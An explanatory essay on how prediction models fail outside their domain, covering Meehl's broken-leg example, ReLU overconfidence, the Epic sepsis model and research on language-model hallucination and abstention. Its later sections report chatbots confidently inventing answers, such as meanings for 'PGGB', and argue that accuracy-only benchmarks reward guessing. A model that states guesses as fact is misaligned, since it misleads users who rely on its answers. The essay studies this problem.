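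In Meehl's best-known example, a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and gives a probability of 90%. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now ignore the formula, but its answer is still 90% because it has no term for broken legs. They are so rare that the data contained too few, or none, to show their effect, whereas MYCIN had no rule about replacing fluid because the specialists took that for granted.

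The example doesn't justify overriding a formula whenever a case seems special. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. Ten of the cases involve something like a broken leg, and the formula gets all ten wrong. It gets 80% of the others right. A clinician who reverses only those ten predictions gains ten right answers. A less careful clinician reverses the same ten and 90 ordinary ones. The formula had 72 of those 90 right and 18 wrong, so this clinician gains 28 right answers but loses 72, and does worse than the formula alone.

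Grove and Meehl's 136 studies provide little evidence about how well clinicians recognize rare exceptions. The review excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement but the formula had to predict every case. This was fair, since the clinicians could have skipped the hardest cases, but an expert who declines to judge a strange case may be showing a skill the formula lacks. In the parole study, the psychiatrists left many cases undecided while the count covered everyone, but full coverage is an advantage only if the formula is reliable in every case.

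Clinicians often object that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula with a 20% advantage over clinicians could lose 10% in a new clinic and still be ahead. They add that a clinician's judgement comes from experience with particular patients too, and may transfer no better. Their reply assumes no positive reason to think the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones. They suggest checking the formula by tallying its hits and misses on a few hundred local cases, which a clerk could do.

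### A model fitted on inputs from 0 to 10

A formula can include the right fact and still fail if the value of that fact is far outside the range in the data. Suppose a logistic model predicts whether a painkiller will help a patient, using only the daily dose *x* in milligrams. A logistic model calculates the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and converts them into a probability. The patients in the data took between 0 and 10 milligrams, and the fitted model is

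log-odds = 0.5(*x* − 5),

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)).

| Dose *x* | Log-odds | Probability that the drug helps | Data at this dose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.5 | 7.6% | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 10 | 2.5 | 92.4% | Yes |
| 20 | 7.5 | 99.94% | No |
| 40 | 17.5 | 99.999997% | No |

The model gives odds of about 40 million to one that a 40-milligram dose of the drug will help, although no patient in the data took more than 10 milligrams. It would give the same odds even if the drug were poisonous at 40 milligrams.

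The probability depends on how far the dose is from 5 milligrams, the decision boundary where the two outcomes are equally likely, and not on how many patients took a similar dose. The data may include hundreds of patients who took about 5 milligrams, but the model still gives 50% there because the drug helps half of them. Its prediction is almost certain at 40 milligrams, even though no patient took a similar dose.

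The certainty comes from the assumption that the log-odds follow a straight line. Consider a second model:

log-odds = 0.5(*x* − 5) − max(0, *x* − 10).

Up to 10 milligrams, the last term is zero and the two models give identical predictions, so they fit the data equally well and no amount of data from that range could show which is better. Above 10 milligrams, the second model's log-odds start to fall. At 40 milligrams they are −12.5, a probability of about 0.0004% that the drug will help, while the first model predicts that it almost certainly will.

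### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

The term max(0, *x* − 10) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. A ReLU gives zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network with many ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input, so the scores can bend only at the borders between regions.

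In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks become almost certain far from their data, much as the logistic model does. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks that use ReLUs or a close variant, with a linear output layer. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in any region where the network is linear. Under these conditions, if almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger positive numbers, the softmax confidence in one class approaches 100%.

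The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin through *x*. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a line that leaves a region can't enter it again. The line must therefore eventually stay in one region for good. In that last region, the score of class *k* is

score*ₖ*(*αx*) = *α*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ,

where *v*ₖ is the list of weights for class *k* and *a*ₖ is a constant. The difference between the scores of two classes is

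*α*(*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ) · *x* + (*a*ₖ − *a*ⱼ).

Since the weights differ, (*v*ₖ − *v*ⱼ) · *x* is zero only for special directions, which is why the theorem includes the words "almost every". In all other directions, one class's score grows fastest, and its lead over each of the others increases in proportion to *α*. If the lead grows by 0.2 for each unit of *α* in a two-class network, it reaches 10 at about *α* = 50, where softmax gives a confidence of 99.995%.

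Hein and colleagues point out that some common fixes can't prevent this. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant before softmax, but the gap between the top score and the others still grows as inputs move farther from the data. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence.

Some classifiers avoid this problem. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example's contribution to an input's scores fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so softmax divides the confidence almost equally among the classes, giving each about 10% if there are ten. Hein and colleagues wrote that proving something similar for a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

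The theorem doesn't directly apply to ordinary images, because it requires inputs that can be arbitrarily large and pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. It also doesn't specify how far away an input must be before the confidence becomes extreme. And it doesn't cover the networks behind most language models, because their attention layers multiply inputs together and so are not piecewise linear.

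Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune had already shown in 2014 that networks could be very confident about meaningless images. They started with meaningless pictures and repeatedly kept changes that raised a classifier's confidence. The resulting "fooling images" looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but the network labelled many of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks are obsolete and a deliberate search for the worst inputs doesn't show how a classifier handles the odd inputs it is likely to receive. Later researchers, including Hein and colleagues, also tested classifiers on real photographs from unrelated collections and found ways to train networks to be less confident about images that look like noise.

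### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model to warn staff about patients at risk. It was a logistic model, like the one in the painkiller example but with many more inputs, and it gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it using data on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

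In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, whose data Epic had not used to develop it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 and found the model poorly calibrated.

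With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients. The model also identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

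Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. It also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The last point is fair, since the purpose of a warning system is to find such patients. But changing the threshold can't improve the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed.

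Epic also compared its model with simpler scores that hospitals already used. In Epic's own analysis, the model detected more sepsis than one common score, SIRS, while alerting for 27% fewer patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. So a hospital choosing between the two could reasonably have preferred Epic's model even if the model's warnings were poor.

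In 2022 Epic released a second version that switched to a model based on decision trees and adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition had not existed when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals could now adjust the model using their own patients' records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert from the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

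The scores still mean different things in different places. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan and kept treating 30 as a low score would miss patients. False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours.

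Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the new version's scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. This advice works like abstention, and it is much better than a confident score based on missing data. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the published accuracy applies to only 70% of the cases there.

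By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### Different patients or a different question?

People sometimes cite the first Epic sepsis model as an example of what happens when a model is used on patients unlike those in its data, and there is some evidence for this. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

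However, very sick patients may be harder to judge. Many have a fever, a fast pulse or failing organs for other reasons, so sepsis is hard to distinguish even with a model trained on thousands of similar patients. The 2026 results support this explanation. Every hospital had adjusted the new version to its own patients, so they were no longer unfamiliar to the model, but the AUROC was still lower at the two large referral centres (0.82 and 0.85) than at the other two sites (0.90 and 0.92).

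A third explanation is that Epic trained the model to predict something other than what hospitals wanted to know. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at about the time they recognized it. Hospitals wanted to know which patients had sepsis that nobody had recognized yet. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was about how to define sepsis and its onset.

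*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing matters, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The first model's AUROC was 0.87 using every score up to the patient's discharge. It was 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the analysis also excluded scores from after staff had begun tests or treatment for possible sepsis.

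The first model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, which raises the score, so if an evaluation includes these later scores, the model's measured performance partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage. Some of the fall may instead occur because a model has less information about a patient early in a stay.

All three figures come from the same hospital, so a difference between Michigan's patients and Epic's can't explain the fall from 0.87 to 0.47. The first model's failure was therefore mostly weak performance on the question hospitals cared about, and the change of patients probably made it somewhat worse. This is still an out-of-domain failure, because a domain is a class of questions. The model's domain included whether a doctor was treating a patient for sepsis, but not whether the same patient would develop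 sepsis that no doctor had noticed.

It is unclear how much each of Epic's changes helped, because the 2026 study tested the new definition of sepsis, the new type of model and the local adjustment only in combination. But the study also tested the new version on scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, and the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

### Remedies inside the model

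Some remedies change the model so that it gives lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. (Others leave the model alone and check the input separately, for example by measuring how far it is from the training data.)

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different samples of the data. The user averages their probabilities, so confidence falls when their predictions disagree. The two painkiller models above average about 50% at 40 milligrams. That average is sensible only because one model's curve turns downwards after 10 milligrams. Ten straight-line models with slightly different upward slopes would all give a probability near 100% that the drug helps at that dose.

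The theorem shows that, far from the training data, each ReLU network in an ensemble approaches 100% confidence in some class. The ensemble's average confidence in a class therefore approaches the share of networks that predict it. If seven out of ten predict "dog", the ensemble's confidence in "dog" approaches 70%. If all ten do, it approaches 100%. Networks trained on the same pictures may well predict the same class, since the same features separated cats from dogs for all of them.

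Bayesian methods average over many possible models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Suppose the slope in the painkiller model is uncertain and normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, while the boundary stays at 5. At a very large dose, every positive slope gives a probability near 100% and every negative slope gives one near 0%, so the average approaches the probability that the slope is positive, about 97.7%. This is better than 99.999997%, but confidence still rises with distance, from about 88% at 10 milligrams. Averaging over slopes does not allow for the line bending.

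Hein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles and dropout, a method often used to approximate Bayesian averaging, help with calibration on ordinary inputs but can't be relied on to detect out-of-domain inputs. The calculations above suggest that this is because both methods measure disagreement among models that may share a mistaken assumption.

Training on noise gives the network examples of inputs it should be unsure about. In Hein and colleagues' version, half of each batch of training images are real and half are noise, made by scrambling the pixels of real images or choosing pixel values at random, and then blurring the result. The network learns to label the real images correctly and to divide its confidence equally among all the labels when shown noise. In a stronger version, a program first alters each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and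 the network then trains on the altered image. The fooling images were produced by the same kind of search for inputs that make a network confident.

The stronger version greatly reduced confidence on noise and reduced it somewhat on unrelated images, with about the same accuracy on the original task. However, the builders still have to decide what counts as unfamiliar. A cat-and-dog classifier trained to give low confidence on static may still label a fox as a dog with high confidence, because a fox looks much more like a dog than like static. The network also still uses ReLUs, so the theorem still applies as inputs grow without limit.

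In 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that a network's random initial settings can make it overconfident before it has learned anything, and that this overconfidence can carry over into later training. Their remedy is to train the network briefly on random noise before using any real data. Press.lv reports that networks trained this way distinguished familiar from unfamiliar inputs better and gave fewer confident answers when they should have been unsure. Presumably this works because nothing in the noise favors one label over another.

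The warm-up is appealing because it is brief and doesn't require builders to guess which strange inputs users will enter. But Press.lv gives no measurements of the improvement and doesn't compare it with using noise throughout training. The network's initially low confidence may also rise as it learns from real data, particularly for inputs that resemble that data.

*Slumbering to Precision* (2026) presents a method, modelled on sleep, that feeds a trained network noise with the same general statistics as its usual inputs and adjusts the connections according to which units are active together. The method requires no labelled data and improved several measures of calibration. But, as with the expert who answered 100 questions, better calibration on average doesn't establish that the network behaves better outside its domain.

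None of these remedies would have helped Epic's first sepsis model much. Michigan's patients didn't resemble noise, and an ensemble of models trained on the same billing codes and antibiotic orders would probably have agreed about most of them. A hospital could have found the problem by keeping a tally of hits and misses, as Grove and Meehl recommended in 1996, provided it counted only warnings that came before a doctor had acted.

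## Do language models know where their knowledge ends?

Epic's sepsis model answered only one kind of question. A language model will answer questions about sepsis, tax law or Roman pottery, and nobody has written down which of these it answers reliably. Its competence is broad but uneven, even within one subject. A model that gets every country's capital right may get many minor politicians' birthdays wrong, and it will state the wrong birthdays as fluently as the correct capitals.

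MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when a doctor typed in a bacterium it had no rules about. A language model lacks this crude form of refusal because it can produce a plausible continuation of almost any text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them gave the right answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain, or replied that it didn't know.

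*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates "data uncertainty", which comes from a gap in the question, from "model uncertainty", which comes from a gap in the model's knowledge or skill. Nobody can say when John Smith was born without knowing which John Smith is meant, and the user can fix that by adding a detail. The meaning of PGGB is on record, but these models failed to give it, and that kind of gap calls for a search or a different source. Most tests of abstention use questions that nobody could answer, probably because testers can write them without first finding out which questions each model can answer.

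### Why training produces guesses

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compared the resulting models to students who guess on hard exam questions. Their 2026 follow-up proves that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors.

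The proof compares writing a true statement with recognizing one. Take a large set of statements, half true and half false, and use the model to sort them by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could write, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. The ratio *V*/*E* is usually small, and so is *δ* after pretraining. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so *V*/*E* is about 0.003 for birthdays. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and *δ* is close to zero, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

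Sorting correct statements from errors is easy where there is a pattern to learn. Spelling follows regularities that appear in nearly every sentence, but a birthday can't be worked out from other facts about a person, so a model that never saw it can't infer it. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the share of facts a pretrained model gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once helps estimate how many are missing altogether, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

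So a language model has a domain of competence, but for facts like these its boundary depends on how often each fact appeared in the training text, which no user has read.

*Innovation* (2026) raises a difficulty with Kalai and Vempala's 2024 version of this theory, which had no independent notion of truth. It defined a fact as a statement that could occur in the source documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, presumably even a true one. The 2026 proof separates valid statements from errors, but it still assumes that everything in the training text is valid. It therefore doesn't cover a popular myth that a model has learned from thousands of pages.

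### How scoring rewards guessing

Training after pretraining could teach models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p*, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining.

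Exams for people sometimes discourage guessing by taking off points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score at 50% chance of being right | Expected score at 80% chance of being right |
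| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

The top row shows ordinary accuracy scoring, under which both guesses have a positive expected score. At a threshold of 0.75, the coin-flip guess loses a point on average.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5 mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a company choosing by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini. They also reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority score answers as simply right or wrong. They conclude that another specialized hallucination test wouldn't change much while the main tests still reward guessing.

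Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer concerned with leaderboard rank would have reason to leave it out. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for errors, including a penalty of zero, where the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

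The same experiment suggests that incentives are only part of the problem. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The questions stated the penalty, and the models abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues could reply that models learned to guess when they were trained for accuracy, and that a sentence of instructions can't undo this. That may be right, but then changing the rules of a test won't by itself make today's models well calibrated.

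Even if guessing raises benchmark scores, benchmarks may not be why models guess. Companies don't have to maximize accuracy, and OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, released GPT-5 mini anyway. To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same model under both scoring rules. Ren and colleagues came fairly close. Using only rewritten maths problems, they trained two small Qwen models with a method that gave a higher reward for correctly reporting uncertainty than for a wrong answer. The models became better at recognizing uncertainty, including on factual questions, and were about as accurate as before. Rewards can therefore change this behaviour, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the original guessing came from benchmarks.

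OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. A model that responds to every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it also never gives an answer. It is harder to build a model that abstains only on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

### Asking about things that do not exist

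In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) gave language models a test like the one Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning gave people. They made 62,411 foils by recombining pieces of real names and terms. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and other foils include "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They discarded any foil that appeared in a collection of text more than 2.3 trillion words and word fragments long. Another language model then classified which responses were abstentions, and the rest counted as hallucinations.

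Jung and Gonen ran the whole test on six small open models and parts of it on fifteen others. The wording of the question strongly affected the results. The six models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same change in wording raised the rate on invented terms from 2.8% to 35%. GPT-OSS 20B, on its lowest reasoning setting, went from 4.1% when asked whether a thing existed to 72.7% when asked about a place, such as where it was discovered. It must often have given a place of discovery for a term that it would have called invented if asked directly.

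Hallucination rates also differed greatly between models. Over the whole test, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. But the models with the lowest rates also tended to abstain more often on common, real concepts, so their rates were low partly because they abstained more in general.

Models with more parameters (the values that training adjusts) did not always do better. Among the Qwen 3 models, the hallucination rate on the meaning of invented terms fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. For Llama 3, it was 26.4% at 8 billion and 50.9% at 70 billion.

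Specialist training had mixed effects too. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about invented medical terms less than the general version (47.2% compared with 90.1%). A medical version of Mistral hallucinated more than the general one (76.0% compared with 66.8%), and so did a legal version (89.7% compared with 63.8%). These last two resemble the finance students whose introductory course made them claim more knowledge of invented financial terms, although the cause may be different in a machine.

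Even a response that counts as an abstention can mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found that 11 contained false claims about related subjects.

Some of the foils are also less absurd than others. Levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor who came across "levamisole dermatitis" would probably guess that it meant a skin inflammation caused by the drug. A model that gave the same answer would count as abstaining if it presented it as a guess, but as hallucinating if it stated it as fact. The rates are therefore better for comparing models and wordings than for estimating how often users get harmful nonsense.

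Users rarely ask about things that don't exist, so testing models on invented concepts is useful mainly if it predicts how they handle rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, how often models abstained on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with how often they abstained on rare real concepts, compared with 0.322 for common ones. This is good evidence that models treat rare and invented concepts alike, but it doesn't show whether their answers about the rare ones were right.

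### Reasoning models

AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tested models on many kinds of unanswerable question. Jung and Gonen report its finding that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, even though writing out a long chain of working before they answer might be expected to help them notice when a question has no answer.

Ren and colleagues found a similar but less uniform pattern when they tested 18 models on UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer a question, label it as data uncertain, or label it as beyond its own ability. One measure, scored from 0 to 100, combines the share of its failures that a model labels as beyond its ability with how reliable that label is. On maths, the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 without reasoning and zero with it, although its accuracy was about the same (78.9% and 80.0%).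 Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training teaches models to treat every problem as solvable, so when they fail, they attribute the failure to missing information in the question.

On factual questions, however, reasoning raised the same score from 4.0 to 35.6 for one smaller Qwen3 model and from 55.2 to 65.0 for another. The maths questions may also be a poor test of self-knowledge. The answerable ones came from olympiad competitions, while the unanswerable ones were much easier problems with a necessary fact removed. A model could do well by labelling every olympiad-style problem as beyond its ability, without any information about which problems it could solve.

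It is also unclear whether the harm comes from reasoning itself or from the training that produces it. In Jung and Gonen's tests, reasoning models hallucinated more than the others overall, but GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one. Its hallucination rate on invented terms and places fell from 72.7% to 43.9%. But on the medium setting the model often ran out of space before finishing, and the figures leave out unfinished responses, which may have differed from the finished ones.

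### Confidence signals inside the model

A model that gives a confident wrong answer may still contain some sign of doubt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a sign exists and whether it affects what the model does.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. Researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip in the second about ten times as strongly as the questions' difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer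 or abstain.

This doesn't mean that GPT-4o abstained well. Compared with the first round, it gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error loses more than about 1.5 times the points that a right answer earns. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. This is partly because the instructions included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe, although every question had a correct option.

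To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues directly altered the confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's average internal activity on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. The difference gave them a "direction" for confidence, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time with no change, 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence, and 66.5% with the strongest push away from it.

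That is convincing evidence that the signal influences abstention, but the signal may still be a poor guide to which answers are right. When the researchers pushed Gemma towards doubt, it skipped two thirds of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 59.2%, compared with 53.7% when they pushed it towards confidence. Gemma's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore seems to have had a better signal than its poor decisions about when to abstain suggest.

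Telling a model when to abstain is also unreliable. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues instructed models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but tended to be too cautious. The same wording had almost no effect on Gemma at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers generated 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. All these results come from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

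Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why a model may answer a question even when its internal activity indicates that the question is unanswerable. In ten open models with 3B to 14B parameters, they compared the scores of the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "Unsure", just before the model began its response. The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. The gap between the scores indicated fairly well whether a question was answerable, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

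Nguyen and colleagues then traced the gap to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. The components that favour answering mostly act in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstention mostly act later, when they are often too weak to reverse the decision. To check this, they switched components off and turned them up. Switching off the components that favour abstention turned abstentions into answers about twice as often as it turned answers into abstentions. Surprisingly, switching off those that favour answering also produced more answers. It also made the models worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so these components evidently do more than promote answering.

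Turning up the abstention components moderately reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it also raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the models had merely become more cautious. The researchers got a real improvement by reading the components instead of altering them. They trained a small separate network to decide from the components' activity whether the model should answer. This was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own preference, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained useful information that their own responses did not reflect. (Confidence filters outside a model can draw on signals like these.)

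However, this study covers only questions that are unanswerable as posed, such as those with a supporting document removed, so it doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues cite other research that is closer to the PGGB case. It found circuits that respond to whether the model recognizes a name, and hallucinations that occur when these circuits misfire. Fradera explained overclaiming in people similarly, saying that an invented word can feel familiar enough for people to mistake it for something they have learned.

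### What search changes

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. For a question like "What does PGGB stand for?", searching may be enough, because the answer is on record. Jung and Gonen also noticed that search often helped commercial chatbots abstain on their foils, probably because the search returned no matches.

Most unanswerable questions contain ordinary words, and a search for them nearly always returns something. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from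 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

The harm was less widespread than the average suggests. More than half of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. None of the other eight fell by more than six points, and one rose slightly. The gain in accuracy was much more consistent, so search helped most of these models more than it hurt them, at least on a set with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

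How often the models abstained depended heavily on what the search returned. Xie and colleagues sorted the results for unanswerable questions into pages that seemed to support an answer and pages that suggested there was none. The six models in this part of the study abstained 16% to 20% of the time when a search found only pages that seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when it found only pages suggesting there was none. But such pages made up only 13% to 22% of the results. People seldom publish a page to say that nobody knows something, so a search engine gives a biased picture of what is knowable.

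GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones. The easy geography quiz similarly made people more likely to claim they knew towns that didn't exist.

Simple instructions improved abstention more than better search results did. Xie and colleagues tried telling models that abstaining was acceptable, showing them examples of it, and having them first assess whether a question could be answered. On average, these methods raised correct abstention by 11.5 points and lowered accuracy by less than two points. When they added documents to the search collection saying that a question had no answer, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points. Even with the best of these methods, the models answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The questions came from existing benchmarks, so the rates may be quite different for questions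 people type into a chatbot.

### Have more capable models closed the gap?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to the website Live in the Future, the model answered 57% of the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, a record at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate is presumably the share of the other 43% of questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, since it can't be a share of all the questions when more than half of the answers were right.

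On that reading, GPT-5.5 got about 57 of every 100 questions right and 38 wrong, and abstained on 5. Under the scoring rule above, it would score higher than a model that always abstains if the penalty for an error is one point (57 − 38 = 19), but far lower if the penalty is three (57 − 114 = −57). These are second-hand figures for one model, and later models may well abstain more.

UA-Bench has a clearer example of a more accurate model being worse at recognizing its own failures. On factual questions that models had to answer without search, Gemini 3 Flash was right 32.3% of the time and the older GPT-4o only 10.4%. But on the measure of recognizing failures, Gemini scored 29.0 and GPT-4o 66.6.

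Some evidence points the other way. Ren and colleagues found that large commercial models were generally better than open ones at saying why they were uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues found that, within a family, larger models generally had a stronger internal signal of whether a question is answerable. So greater capability may well give a model better information about its limits without making it act on that information.

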